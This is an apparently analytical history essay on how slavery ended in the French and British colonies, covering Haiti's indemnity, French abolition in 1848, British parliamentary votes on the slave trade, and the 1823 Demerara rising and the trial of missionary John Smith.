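Freed people in Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue had weapons, and some of their commanders in each colony sided with France. In Guadeloupe, the French disarmed many of the black troops at once and beat the rest within three weeks. In Saint-Domingue, the black regiments were still intact when their officers decided to fight the French. Freedom lasted where formerly enslaved people kept an army. French Guiana fits this pattern because freed people there had no army that could stop Hugues from restoring slavery.

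But an army may not have been enough. Saint-Domingue was farther from France and had more than fifteen times the area of Guadeloupe and about five times the population, with mountains where fighters could hold out for months. Yellow fever struck both expeditions, and it killed Richepance too, but only in September, after he had won. Britain was at peace with France throughout the war in Guadeloupe, but its navy later helped to defeat Rochambeau in Saint-Domingue. By May 1802 Leclerc held the ports and had won over nearly every important general. Without the fever and the British navy, he might well have won.

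### What France charged Haiti

Haiti was still unrecognised after its victory when, in 1825, King Charles X sent the baron de Mackau with a squadron of warships to offer recognition on terms. Haiti was to pay 150 million gold francs, which *Haïti 1825-2025* (2025) describes as a demand made under the threat of French gunboats. According to a deputy's question on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the money would compensate the former owners of land and enslaved people, in five equal instalments, and France would pay only half the usual customs duties. Haiti's president, Jean-Pierre Boyer, accepted.

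Haiti had to borrow from French banks to pay the indemnity, so it owed interest and fees as well, which is why historians speak of a "double debt". France cut the indemnity to 90 million francs in 1838, according to Le Relief Haiti's *The French Parliament Examines the Process of Restituting the Double Debt*. DW dates the last payment to 1947, while according to the deputy's question the loans ran until 1952.

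Estimates of the cost to Haiti vary widely. *Proposition de loi visant à la réparation des préjudices* (Gustave, Arrighi and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate that Haiti paid the equivalent of $560 million and lost $15 billion to $21 billion in growth. HaitiLibre reports estimates of $21 billion to $115 billion for the debt's present value. The higher figures depend heavily on assumptions about what Haiti would have done with the money.

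French officials have recently begun to revisit the debt. In April 2025, on the bicentenary of the demand, President Emmanuel Macron announced a joint commission with Haiti to study the two countries' history (Reuters, *Macron announces joint Franco-Haiti commission to examine shared past*, 2025). The commission had published nothing by February 2026, according to Odigène's *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission* (2026). In June 2025 the National Assembly voted 53 to 9 for a non-binding resolution on studying how to return the money.

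The Assembly went further and passed Gustave's bill at first reading on 3 December 2026. LCP's *Esclavage* (2026) gives the vote as 134 in favour, with 49 abstentions. The bill would set up one committee on reparations for slavery in general and another to work out what France owes Haiti and how France might return it. HaitiLibre cautions that the bill creates no right to compensation and that the Senate may well reject it.

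### The long delay before 1848

Slavery continued in Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Réunion for a generation after Napoleon. Enslaved people in Martinique rose at Carbet in 1822 and around Saint-Pierre in 1831. Both times the authorities put down the revolt and executed its leaders, and nobody in power in Paris proposed abolition in response.

An antislavery society formed in Paris in 1834, but its members were mostly politicians and other notables, and it lacked the mass following of the British movement. Cyrille Bissette, a man of colour from Martinique, was one of the most outspoken campaigners. A colonial court had sentenced him to branding and the galleys over a pamphlet on the rights of free people of colour. Gustave and colleagues note that he opposed compensating slave owners and in 1834 proposed free, compulsory schools for people once they were freed.

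Parliament studied abolition repeatedly. In 1843 an official commission under the duc de Broglie recommended freeing all enslaved people after ten years and compensating the owners. The government chose a milder bill and laid it before the upper house in May 1844. The Conseil colonial de la Martinique, the planters' elected council, still objected. It complained that the question, until then left to a commission of "utopians and reformers", was no longer mere theory. The bill became law in 1845. It limited punishments and let enslaved people buy their freedom, but it set no date for ending slavery. Mackau, the minister who carried the bill, was the officer who had delivered the ultimatum to Haiti twenty years earlier.

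Victor Schoelcher, a porcelain manufacturer's son, argued for gradual abolition in 1833. After touring Caribbean plantations in 1840–41, he published a book demanding that France free all enslaved people at once. He gave up on reforming slavery, apparently more because of what he saw on the plantations than because of any revolt.

Schoelcher got his chance to end slavery when a revolution overthrew the monarchy in February 1848. François Arago, the new minister responsible for the colonies, meant to leave the question to the assembly that France was about to elect. Schoelcher persuaded him not to wait, warning that enslaved people would revolt if the Republic delayed. On 4 March the provisional government announced that it would free them and put Schoelcher in charge of a commission to draft the law. It signed the decree abolishing slavery on 27 April, a week before the new assembly met.

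The decree ended slavery in each colony two months after its publication there. It left the assembly to decide on compensation, and in 1849 the assembly granted 126 million francs to the former owners and nothing to the freed people.

### The rising in Martinique

By April enslaved people in Martinique knew that Paris had promised them freedom, but officials told them to keep working until the law arrived. On 20 May an owner near Saint-Pierre forbade the drumming that usually accompanied work on the cassava harvest, and the authorities arrested an enslaved man named Romain for defying him. A large crowd demanded his release and got it. As people were returning home on 22 May, armed whites shot at them and killed several. Enslaved people then took over much of Saint-Pierre. They burned a house from which someone had fired on them, and more than thirty people inside died.

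The town council asked the governor, Claude Rostoland, to end slavery immediately. He ended it on 23 May, although he had no authority to do so. Guadeloupe's governor did the same on 27 May to prevent a similar uprising. The commissioner carrying the decree from Paris did not reach Martinique until 3 June.

The provisional government had therefore decided to abolish slavery before the revolt in Saint-Pierre. The revolt brought freedom forward by about ten weeks and spared people in Martinique and Guadeloupe the waiting period, when owners had expected to keep them at work. In Réunion, where nobody rose, the decree took effect as written, and people became free on 20 December, seven months after those in Martinique.

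Fear of revolt also influenced the decision in Paris, since Schoelcher had used it to hurry Arago. The threat of revolt had existed for decades without producing abolition, but in 1848 a committed abolitionist was in a position to use it. This fits the joint explanation better than the events of 1794 did, although the antislavery public in France was still small and abolition depended on a revolution that had started for other reasons.

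France had another opportunity to reverse abolition when Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the nephew of Napoleon, who had restored slavery, seized power in December 1851. His government took away the colonies' seats in parliament and required many freed people to carry work passbooks, but it did not re-enslave them, although they had no army to stop it from trying. By then more people in France probably thought slavery was wrong. The owners had also already taken their compensation and found other ways to make people work.

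## Where British antislavery came from, and what Haiti did to it, 1787–1807

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a society in London to end the British slave trade. The trade was flourishing, and the rising in Saint-Domingue was four years away. The start of this campaign is the strongest evidence for the view that conscience drove abolition, since fear of revolt can hardly account for it.

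### People who disapproved and did nothing

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that a new moral belief can't fully explain why the campaign began when it did, because people had long seen that slavery was wrong. Eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the slave trade were often horrified but did nothing. Brown compares them to people today who accept the case against eating meat and eat it anyway. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that he walks past homeless people in New York each winter, thinks that perhaps he should do something, and goes to work.

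Quakers in Pennsylvania were the first to act against slavery as a group. They had no clergy who could silence dissenters, and they knew slavery firsthand but did not depend on it. By the 1770s they were telling slave-owning members to free their slaves or leave the Society of Friends. Quakers in Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slavery, never became important abolitionists. In London, wealthy Quakers agreed that slaveholding was wrong, but at first they refused to lobby Parliament because they wanted to avoid controversy.

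In their quarrel, Britain and its American colonies each used slavery to discredit the other. The colonists claimed natural rights because appealing to the rights of Englishmen brought them back under the authority of Parliament. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker pamphleteer in Philadelphia, asked why enslaved Africans did not have natural rights too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the captives. Neither side was proposing to free anyone. But once each had blamed the other, people began to see slavery less as a fact of life and more as a wrong for which someone was responsible, and opposing it became a way to show virtue. Britain could also point to American slaveholding as proof that it was the better ruler.

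Brown says that the Revolution made the movement possible, but he doesn't claim that it caused it. He also now gives more weight to cultural change than he did in *Moral Capital*, his book on the subject. By the later eighteenth century people had begun to value strong feeling, and few still believed the old legal story that slaves were war captives whose lives their owners had spared. Even so, in his account conscience doesn't explain the timing well, because many people had disapproved of slavery for generations and organised only when disapproval became useful.

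The campaigners had other motives too. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered much of their evidence, wanted to make a name for himself. Quakers were trying to recover the strictness of their founders, and evangelicals resented planters who kept preachers away from enslaved people. Brown thinks only Benezet had no other purpose that mattered to him as much as opposing slavery, but does not think the others were insincere. He is more critical of their failure to ask enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all the campaigners expected freed people to go on working much as before, and few believed that black and white people were equals.

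### Equiano, Cugoano and the captives on the ships

Black people in Britain were already bringing cases to white sympathisers. In 1783 Olaudah Equiano, a sailor who had bought his freedom, told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the slave ship *Zong*. Its crew had thrown more than 130 captives overboard, and its owners had then claimed on the insurance. In 1786 Ottobah Cugoano, a servant in London, warned Sharp that a man named Henry Demane was about to be shipped to the West Indies, and Sharp got him off the ship.

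Kidnappers had seized Cugoano on the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, when he was about thirteen, and he had been a slave in Grenada. In 1787 he published a book against slavery, known for short as *Thoughts and Sentiments*. The new society asked only for an end to the slave trade, but Cugoano demanded an end to slavery itself. He wanted Britain to send warships to West Africa to stop the traders. He argued that enslaved people had a duty to escape, and that Britons who did nothing shared the guilt.

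Equiano's autobiography, *The Interesting Narrative*, came out in 1789 and went through nine editions in five years. He toured Britain and Ireland to sell it. He also wrote to newspapers and politicians with Cugoano and other black Londoners, under the name Sons of Africa. His book describes his kidnapping in what is now Nigeria and his voyage on a slave ship, although a baptismal record and a ship's muster roll list his birthplace as South Carolina. In 1792 hostile newspapers claimed that he came from the Danish West Indies, and he rebutted them in later editions. Anthis and Anthis (2017) conclude from the campaign's history, in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, that a movement should widely publicize the stories of a few freed victims.

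Parliament's inquiries into the trade questioned captains, surgeons and planters but did not call Equiano, and the House of Commons learned of captives' suffering through white witnesses. In April 1792 William Wilberforce, who led the campaign there, used the evidence of Isaac Wilson, a surgeon whose ship had lost 155 of its 602 captives. The *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* (1792) records that Wilson blamed the deaths mainly on despair. Three captives drowned themselves, and others refused food even when whipped, telling the officer who was forcing them to eat that "presently we shall be no more".

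Wilberforce argued that no rules about space or food could prevent such deaths, because Parliament could not make people live against their will. The captives had no weapons and no audience except the crew, yet their refusal to eat became one of his best arguments against merely regulating the trade. The joint explanation therefore applies even to the period before any revolt had frightened Parliament into acting.

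### The vote of 1792

In April 1791 the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. News of the rising in Saint-Domingue reached London that October. Friends urged Wilberforce to wait a year before trying again, and he complained in a letter that people were panic-struck. He tried again anyway on 2 April 1792, by which time the House had received 508 petitions.

MPs disagreed about who had caused the rising. Wilberforce blamed whites in the colony for denying free people of colour their rights and then splitting among themselves. James Baillie, the agent for Grenada, told the House that the calamity had "originated in Great Britain" with the abolitionists. He said that in 1776 planters had locked only their storehouses, but that every estate now kept weapons.

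Wilberforce also argued that the slave trade caused revolts, because people who had just lost their homes and families were the most ready to rebel. He took the point from the Jamaican planter Edward Long, who thought that importing 27,000 captives in two years was enough to explain mutinies. Wilberforce said that Jamaica now had nearly 300,000 enslaved people and about 20,000 whites, and was still importing more captives.

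The prime minister, William Pitt, used the rising to answer the claim that France would take over any trade Britain gave up. Saint-Domingue had bought three-quarters of the captives that French colonies needed, and it could no longer buy any.

Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed to abolish the slave trade by "moderate measures". The opposition leader, Charles James Fox, said this was like breaking into a man's house and murdering his family with moderation. But the House voted by 193 to 125 to add "gradually" to the motion, then passed it by 230 to 85. Dundas later suggested 1800 as the end date, but members chose 1796 by 151 to 132.

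The Commons first voted for abolition seven months after the largest slave revolt in history began. The panic did not prevent the vote, though it may have encouraged some members to prefer delay. But Henry Addington, the Speaker, said he backed Dundas because he was afraid of damaging the planters' property.

### Fifteen years of defeats

The House of Lords stalled the plan by insisting on hearing its own witnesses, and never agreed to the 1796 date. France declared war on Britain in February 1793, and abolition began to look like an enemy cause. The Earl of Abingdon told the Lords that year that abolition meant nothing more or less than liberty and equality. Clarkson had openly supported the French Revolution, which embarrassed his allies. In 1795 Parliament restricted large public meetings, which made it harder for campaigners to organise mass petitions.

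| Date | House | Decision | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1791 | Commons | Rejects abolition | 163–88 |
| April 1792 | Commons | Votes for gradual abolition | 230–85 |
| February 1793 | Commons | Refuses to return to the subject | 61–53 |
| May 1794 | Lords | Shelves a ban on supplying foreign colonies | 45–4 |
| March 1796 | Commons | Rejects abolition | 74–70 |
| April 1798 | Commons | Rejects abolition | 87–83 |
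| June 1804 | Commons | Passes a bill, which the Lords postpone | 99–33 |
| February 1805 | Commons | Rejects abolition | 77–70 |
| February 1807 | Lords | Gives the abolition bill a second reading | 100–34 |
| February 1807 | Commons | Gives the abolition bill a second reading | 283–16 |

The 1794 bill would have stopped British ships from carrying captives to foreign colonies. Masonic Periodicals' *Parliamentary Proceedings* notes that Lord Grenville, the foreign secretary, moved to shelve it because he wanted total abolition, not a partial measure. In 1806, as prime minister, he got much the same ban through Parliament.

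Saint-Domingue was a French colony, so the harm its revolt did to the campaign is hard to separate from the harm done by France. The war with France seems to have mattered more, because support in the Commons rose after the revolt and fell once the war began. Abolition still lost by only four votes in 1796 and again in 1798, so neither the revolt nor the war had made it unthinkable.

### Britain's own war in Saint-Domingue

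From 1793 Pitt's government tried to conquer Saint-Domingue and keep its people enslaved. Dundas, who had asked for moderation in ending the slave trade, directed the war. The colony had produced about twice as much as all of the British West Indies, according to History Today's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*. Britain sent more than 20,000 soldiers there, and well over half of them died, mostly of yellow fever. The campaign cost £300,000 in 1794 and £2.6 million in 1796. The British left in 1798, after Toussaint Louverture promised not to attack Jamaica.

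Estimates for the Caribbean as a whole are less certain. Geggus (1979), in *Yellow Fever in the 1790s*, repeats a traditional estimate that 50,000 British soldiers and seamen died between 1793 and 1798 and that as many again were discharged as invalids. Another estimate is that 40,000 soldiers had died by the end of 1796.

The government also needed men who could survive the climate, and the colonial assemblies would not supply them. Between 1795 and 1808 it spent some £925,000 buying about 13,400 enslaved men for its new West India Regiments. It was perhaps the largest buyer of enslaved people in those years. British traders shipped more captives in the 1790s than in any earlier decade.

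This is hard to reconcile with the compulsion explanation. By 1798 ministers had seen formerly enslaved soldiers outlast a British army. If fear of revolt had governed their decisions, we would expect them to have tried to limit the number of new captives reaching Britain's islands, but they let the trade grow and bought some of the captives themselves.

### The war measure of 1806

Bonaparte made abolition respectable again by restoring slavery. A British patriot could now oppose the slave trade without seeming to copy the French.

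James Stephen, Wilberforce's brother-in-law and a lawyer who had practised in St Kitts, quickly saw what this made possible. (The Colonial Office adviser of the same name was his son.) In *The Crisis of the Sugar Colonies* (1802), he predicted that the French army would fail to re-enslave Saint-Domingue and warned Britain not to fill newly acquired Trinidad with new captives.

Much of the British slave trade by then supplied foreign colonies, or colonies that Britain had captured and might have to hand back. Stephen and Wilberforce saw that they could attack this part of the trade on wartime grounds alone, since Britain had no reason to supply labour to its enemies and future competitors. The government introduced a bill in 1806, and it passed that May as the Foreign Slave Trade Act, with Wilberforce deliberately staying in the background. Anthis and Anthis recommend that modern campaigners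 take the same approach when moral argument seems insufficient, by finding a wartime law that people can easily accept and that also shrinks the industry they oppose.

The law did shrink the trade. According to Hansard, Lord Howick, who led for the government in the Commons, said in 1807 that this law and earlier restrictions had cut the capital in the trade by four-sevenths. The episode also shows that speeches can be a poor guide to motives, because in 1806 the abolitionists presented a moral aim as a matter of national interest. Politicians often do the opposite and present self-interest as principle.

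### Saint-Domingue in the debates of 1807

On 5 February 1807 Grenville, by then prime minister, opened the Lords debate on the full ban on the slave trade. In his speech, reprinted as *Slave Trade Abolition Bill* (2021), he called justice the "principal foundation" of the measure. He also said that ending the trade was the only way to spare the British islands what had happened in Saint-Domingue. A lawyer for the bill's opponents had argued that bringing in new captives made revolt less likely, because a divided population was easier to govern. Grenville answered that newcomers would remind everyone else of the injustice they had suffered.

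His allies in the Commons made similar arguments. Howick pointed out that unusually large imports of enslaved Africans had preceded the rising. Sir John Doyle added that Dessalines, Haiti's first ruler, was himself an imported African. Many historians, however, think he was born in the colony.

Opponents drew the opposite lesson from Saint-Domingue. According to Hansard, Lord Redesdale told the Lords that "all the horrors of a revolution" would follow in the West Indies if the bill passed. Isaac Gascoyne, a member for Liverpool, expected insurrections within a year. He thought the bill's preamble, which called the trade unjust, would stir up enslaved people as effectively as any French general could. George Hibbert, a merchant who dealt with about 60 Jamaican estates, compared the bill to the "wild projects of reform" that had lately brought so much destruction.

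Some of the government's evidence was poor. Howick claimed that the British islands had never had so few insurrections as in the previous twenty years. But in 1795 and 1796 thousands of enslaved people in Grenada had joined a revolt led by Julien Fédon, a free man of colour, and held most of the island for over a year. Grenville said that planters could manage without imports because deaths in Jamaica exceeded births by only a twenty-fourth of one per cent a year, but the enslaved population fell in most sugar colonies after the ban. Revolts also continued after imports ended. Barbados had a major rising in 1816, when more than nine in ten of its enslaved people had been born on the island.

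The argument that abolition would make the islands safer was a bad one, and it was probably not decisive. Wilberforce had made it in 1792, and it failed to carry immediate abolition then or for years afterwards. By 1807 the moral case was largely won. According to Hansard, one opponent of the bill complained that his own side had conceded "legality, humanity, and justice" and was left arguing about expediency. The safety argument was useful mainly for answering people who agreed that the trade was wrong but feared the consequences of stopping it.

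By 1807, abolishing the slave trade was also fairly cheap. Howick put the trade at 15,000 captives and £250,000 a year, and said that even double that sum would be less than a hundredth of British exports. Gascoyne, however, claimed that the trade employed £2 million. If Howick was closer to the truth, Parliament gave up much less in 1807 than it would have in the 1790s.

Lord Mahon offered another motive. He said that Britain stood alone against Napoleon and could not expect God's protection while it broke God's laws. He clearly thought the trade wicked, but he also hoped that ending it would help win the war. Brown's point about mixed motives applies to Parliament as well as the campaigners.

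### Whether Haiti hastened the ban

C. L. R. James argued in *The Black Jacobins* (1938) that Pitt took up abolition to ruin Saint-Domingue, which bought many of its captives from British traders, and lost interest once he hoped to conquer the colony. The parliamentary debates support only part of this. Pitt was still demanding immediate abolition in April 1792, when the revolt had already wrecked the colony and he had no need to ruin it. During the war, however, he still spoke for abolition but never made it a government measure.

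Seymour Drescher doubts that Haiti helped the British campaign much and stresses that Britain's slave trade and colonies kept growing after the rising. Claudius Fergus, in *Dread of Insurrection* (2009), gives security concerns far more weight. He traces the fear of revolts by newly imported Africans back to the 1760s, well before the campaign began.

Fergus is right that the fear was old, but that makes it harder to explain why Parliament acted in 1807. The largest change since 1792 was that the prime minister, Lord Grenville, and most of his cabinet now wanted abolition and were willing to use the government's power to get it. Haiti helped them less by frightening Parliament than by weakening France's slave trade. France had lost its richest colony for good and the British navy was blockading the others, so Grenville could ask how France was supposed to take over the trade. Hibbert replied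 that it would do so as soon as peace came, but French competition was a weaker threat than when Saint-Domingue was buying tens of thousands of captives a year.

Haiti probably did more to delay the end of slavery itself. Howick told the Commons that freeing people at once would produce horrors like those of Saint-Domingue, and he hoped that slavery would "gradually wear out" without any law to end it. Earl Percy suggested freeing every child born after 1 January 1810, but Parliament did not do so. British campaigners founded no national society against slavery itself until 1823.

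## The Demerara rising of 1823 and the death of John Smith

In August 1823, seven months after British abolitionists founded a national anti-slavery society, their campaign helped set off a revolt in Demerara. Enslaved people there heard that London had sent new orders in their favour. Six weeks after the orders arrived, the colony's government had still not published them. Many concluded that the king had freed them and that their owners were hiding it.

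### What Parliament promised

The new Society for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery did not ask for immediate freedom. On 15 May 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who was taking over from Wilberforce as leader of the campaign in Parliament, asked the Commons to declare slavery repugnant to the British constitution and the Christian religion. He wanted Britain to abolish it gradually, starting with a date from which the children of enslaved people would be free.

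Canning, speaking for the government, replaced this with three resolutions. In the first, the House called for "effectual and decisive measures" to improve the condition of enslaved people. In the second, it looked forward to preparing them for the civil rights of other British subjects. In the third, it said it wanted this as early as was compatible with the well-being of the enslaved, the safety of the colonies and a fair regard for private property. The resolutions set no date and did not mention emancipation. The Commons passed them without a dissenting vote.

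Canning had considered how enslaved people would interpret the resolutions. According to Hansard, he warned that if the House declared slavery incompatible with Christianity, they might take this to mean "their own immediate and unqualified emancipation", and he conceded that they would have good grounds to do so. He said it would then be too late to add qualifications, so he put the doubts and delays into the same vote as the promise. Wilberforce answered that leaving slavery alone was more dangerous than discussing it. He said the planters could hardly be afraid of discussion when their own newspapers printed articles that might tempt people to revolt.

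Canning's careful wording could only work if enslaved people learned what it was.

### Barbados in 1816

A similar misunderstanding had already led to one revolt. In 1815 British abolitionists were pressing for a register of everyone held in slavery, which would expose illegal imports. Many enslaved people in Barbados took the proposal as a sign that slavery was about to end, and in April 1816 some 4,000 of them rose. They set fire to cane fields across several parishes. *Slave Rebellions in the Discourse of British Anti-Slavery* (Matthews, 2002) puts the damage at £175,000, or about a quarter of the year's sugar crop. Some 850 soldiers and militiamen put down the revolt within about three days.

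Colonel Codd, who commanded the troops in Barbados, asked his prisoners whether ill treatment had made them revolt, and they consistently said no. They seem to have risen because they expected freedom and thought the planters were withholding it. Insurgents in Saint-Domingue had told much the same story about the king of France in 1791. After the Barbados revolt, colonial governors should have known that it was dangerous for enslaved people to hear only part of a promise from London.

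### Six weeks of silence

On 7 July 1823, Demerara received the government's instructions that planters stop flogging women and stop using the whip in the fields. Ministers could have imposed these rules because Demerara was a crown colony, but at first they only recommended them. The governor, Major-General John Murray, took them to the colony's council, the Court of Policy. According to Making Freedom's *Demerara Rebellion*, the council discussed them on 21 July and put off a decision. Murray, who owned a plantation himself, announced nothing, but the planters talked about the orders in front of their servants, who told the field workers.

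Murray had also given enslaved people a new grievance in May, when he revived an old order that let them attend only one service on a Sunday, with an overseer watching. The order hurt the congregation of John Smith, a minister whom the London Missionary Society had sent out in 1817. His chapel drew about 800 enslaved people each Sunday. The Society, which Anglicans and Dissenters ran together, had told its missionaries to say nothing that might make enslaved people discontented. Murray had threatened to banish Smith if he taught any of them to read.

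Smith followed his instructions in public, but he wrote in his private journal about what he saw. In October 1822 he still thought that owners would treat enslaved people better once they had some education. In July 1823, a month before the revolt, a plantation manager told him that if amelioration stopped him from flogging women, he would lock them up without food. Smith wrote that night that slavery could never be mitigated and that "the system must be abolished".

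### The rising

The main organisers were Jack Gladstone, a cooper of about thirty, and other skilled men whose work let them move between plantations. Jack lived on Success, an estate owned by John Gladstone, the father of the future prime minister. Jack's father, Quamina, was born in Africa and was the senior deacon at Smith's chapel.

On Sunday 17 August the leaders met at Success. *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823* describes their arguments. A man named Sandy wanted to avoid the bloodshed of "the Barbados business" by simply stopping work and asking for another free day. Most of the others wanted freedom, and one objected that the soldiers would shoot them like fools if they just laid down their tools. They decided to lock the managers and overseers in the stocks, so that nobody could fetch troops, and to seize the guns on the estates. After three days without work they would go to the governor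 and ask for their freedom. If he refused, they hoped at least to get three days a week for themselves. Quamina wanted to wait until they knew what the new law said, but his son called him an old fool.

They rose on Monday evening. The usual estimate is that 9,000 to 12,000 people on about sixty plantations took part. The under-secretary for the colonies, Robert Wilmot Horton, later gave the district's whole enslaved population as 13,000. Mills, in *Quamina, do you hear this?*, questions whether everyone on those estates joined an armed revolt, and the higher figures look more like a count of residents than of rebels. The rebels mostly locked up their captives and left them alive. Some whipped or slapped managers who had been cruel to them, and they fired back when whites shot at them.

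That night some forty men with cutlasses stopped Murray on the road and told him they wanted "our rights". He explained the new rules on flogging, apparently the first official account of the orders that any enslaved people in the colony had heard. According to Murray, they answered that the rules were no comfort to them, that God had made them of the same flesh and blood as whites, and that their good king had sent orders to free them. As more men arrived, Murray hurried away and declared martial law.

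The largest confrontation took place at the Bachelor's Adventure plantation, where Lieutenant-Colonel John Leahy and 400 to 500 troops faced 3,000 to 4,000 rebels. Jack Gladstone gave the officers a paper in which captive managers stated that the rebels had treated them well. Leahy asked what the crowd wanted and wrote down the answers. He later testified that some wanted freedom, but more asked for three days a week, or for two, with Sunday free for church. He later destroyed the list because he thought it was useless. After about an hour, some rebels shouted to seize the officers, and Leahy ordered his men to fire.

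The counts of the dead are hard to compare because several include the wounded. Matthews cites estimates by the historians James Walvin and Michael Craton.

| What the figure covers | Number | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels shot at Bachelor's Adventure | About 200 | *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823* |
| Rebels killed or wounded there | 150 | The abolitionists' society |
| Rebels killed or wounded in the whole rising | 225 | The governor's records |
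| All enslaved people killed | 250 | Walvin |
| Enslaved people executed after trial | 33, of 72 tried | Craton |
| Whites killed | Two or three | *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823* |

The fighting ended in August 1823, but the trials went on until January 1824. The courts sentenced some men to as many as 1,000 lashes, which could kill, and soldiers displayed the heads of ten executed men on poles. A search party shot Quamina in the bush, and the authorities hung his body in chains outside Success. Nobody had shown that he took part in the rising, and his last known advice was against it. Jack Gladstone saved his own life by agreeing to testify against Smith.

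### The trial of John Smith

The colonists were sure that a white man was behind the revolt. On 21 August soldiers arrested Smith after he refused to serve in the militia. They held Smith, who already had tuberculosis, first in a hot, foul room and then in a damp one above stagnant water. On 13 October a court martial began to try him for stirring up discontent, concealing the planned revolt and corresponding with its leaders.

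The charge of concealment depended on a conversation on the eve of the rising. Bristol, one of the rebels, testified that he and Quamina had gone to ask Smith whether freedom had come. By his account, Smith told them that a good law had come but no freedom. When Quamina said that Jack Gladstone and another man wanted to take it by force, Smith answered that the soldiers would be too strong and that the Christians should keep out of it. Quamina was dead and could not testify, and the two surviving accounts conflicted. Bristol swore that nobody else was in the room, while Seaton swore that he had been there too but did not mention soldiers or force.

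Even in Bristol's version, Smith had argued against a revolt, so his crime was failing to report it. The court sentenced him to death and recommended mercy. He died in prison on 6 February 1824. A week later the colonial secretary, Lord Bathurst, wrote to the king about lifting the death sentence, not knowing that Smith was dead. Some accounts wrongly say that the colony executed him.

### From embarrassment to petitions

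News of the rising reached the abolitionists' committee in October 1823 and at first put them on the defensive, as planters blamed them for the revolt. Thomas Clarkson told an audience in Ipswich that the only reports came from planters, who had every reason to exaggerate. Brougham, a lawyer and one of the campaign's best speakers, retreated much further. In February 1823 an anonymous article in the *Edinburgh Review* had said that ending slavery, by force if necessary, was "not merely a right, but an imperative duty". Matthews gives good evidence that Brougham wrote it. In June 1824 Brougham told the Commons that freedom would be a curse to enslaved people if it came suddenly or by violence.

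The campaign continued. In December the committee asked Clarkson to tour fourteen counties and collect petitions, up from the nine it had earlier planned. But ministers had become more cautious. According to Hansard, Canning said in March 1824 that if he had to choose between permanent slavery and immediate abolition, he might have to prefer things as they were.

Smith's death gave the abolitionists a case they could press without defending a revolt. More than 200 petitions about him reached the Commons that spring. The London Missionary Society organised them, using methods borrowed from the abolitionists. It wrote to supporters all over the country and sent the trial record to every member of the Commons and a hundred peers. But it asked Parliament only to reverse the sentence and protect missionaries in future, and its petitioners said expressly that they were not raising the question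 of slavery.

### Brougham's motion

On 1 June 1824 Brougham asked the Commons to declare its "serious alarm and deep sorrow" at the breach of law and justice in Smith's trial. His motion also asked the king to secure justice in Demerara for missionaries, enslaved people and everyone else.

He first blamed the colonial government for the revolt, because it had let people guess for weeks at what the orders said. He then attacked the court, arguing, according to Hansard, that English law had not allowed martial law over civilians since the Petition of Right of 1628. Courts martial existed only under the Mutiny Acts, which covered soldiers, and Smith was a clergyman. Even if an emergency could justify such a court, the revolt was over by the end of August and the trial did not begin until October. The judges had also used Smith's private journal against him and admitted hearsay only when it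 hurt him.

Wilmot Horton replied that a civil court would have been worse for Smith, who would have faced a judge and eight frightened planters. Eleven of the thirteen members of the court martial were soldiers with no other tie to the colony. He said they recommended mercy because they never meant Smith to be hanged. He also read out the journal entry in which Smith gave up on amelioration, and said that no missionary should hold such an opinion in a slave colony. He called Smith an enthusiast, which at the time meant something close to a fanatic.

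When the debate resumed on 11 June, Stephen Lushington, another abolitionist lawyer, attacked the evidence. He made a strong argument that Bristol and Seaton contradicted each other and, as rebels, were testifying to save their own lives. He made a worse one when he reminded the House that colonists themselves thought enslaved witnesses unreliable, and quoted with approval a planter who said that black people could not carry a message accurately. Abolitionists had spent years asking colonial courts to hear such witnesses, but Lushington was now using the planters' argument for excluding them to clear a white man.

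The trial drew in Thomas Denman, a member of Parliament who was not campaigning against slavery. He belonged to no missionary society and said he would rather leave West Indian questions alone for the time being, if the people of Demerara would let him. He compared the rising to a strike, and asked whether anyone would accuse a man in England of treason for keeping quiet when he knew that workers planned to stop work over an unpublished rule about wages.

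Canning gave the most effective reply. He agreed that nobody should have carried out the sentence, and said that ministers had ordered Smith home for trial but the order came too late. But he could not believe that Smith had noticed nothing. Smith had been expecting some upheaval for months, had passed the governor's door twice the day before the revolt, and had torn up a letter that made the danger plain. Canning thought that Smith had kept silent because he didn't want to be an informer, which he said was forgivable in a man but no excuse in law. He therefore moved "the previous question", a procedure that let the House decline to vote on a motion without rejecting it.

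Brougham said that leaving his motion undecided would be unjust to both sides, and that he would rather lose outright. According to Hansard, 146 members voted to decide on the motion and 193 voted not to. Parliament did not condemn the court, but 146 votes was a large minority for a censure of colonial justice that the government opposed.

### Why Smith and not Quamina

Quamina was a deacon in Smith's church. The colonists killed him without a trial, on weaker evidence than they had against Smith, and displayed his body for months. The petitioners asked for nothing on his behalf and did not ask for justice for the other two hundred or so dead.

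Some of the reasons are practical. The Missionary Society had members in towns across Britain and a reason to defend its minister. Smith left a journal and a trial record, whereas almost everything we have from the rebels is what they told a court that could hang them. He had also hurt nobody, so people could take his side without deciding whether enslaved people were entitled to revolt. Race mattered too. British Dissenters could easily imagine a court martial treating them as it had treated Smith. Many of their ancestors had suffered for their religion, as Brougham reminded the House. Few of them could imagine themselves in Quamina's place, though he shared their faith.

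Craton thinks that British abolitionists cared far more about Smith than about the 250 enslaved people who died. Matthews disagrees, and shows that the leaders regularly condemned the deaths of both. Wilberforce said that Smith's case mattered most for what it revealed about the planters' resistance to reform. Matthews seems right about the leaders, although she concedes that they called Smith a martyr and never used the word for the rebels. She offers much less evidence about the wider public, and the petitions suggest that Craton was right about them.

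So the British public did care about enslaved people, but the rising moved opinion mainly because the planters were foolish enough to punish a white minister for it, a man who resembled the public. This fits the joint explanation, though it is unflattering. White colonists repeated the mistake elsewhere. In Barbados a crowd destroyed a Methodist chapel and drove out its missionary in 1823, and whites in Jamaica did the same on a larger scale after the revolt of 1831–32.

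### How abolitionists learned to talk about revolts

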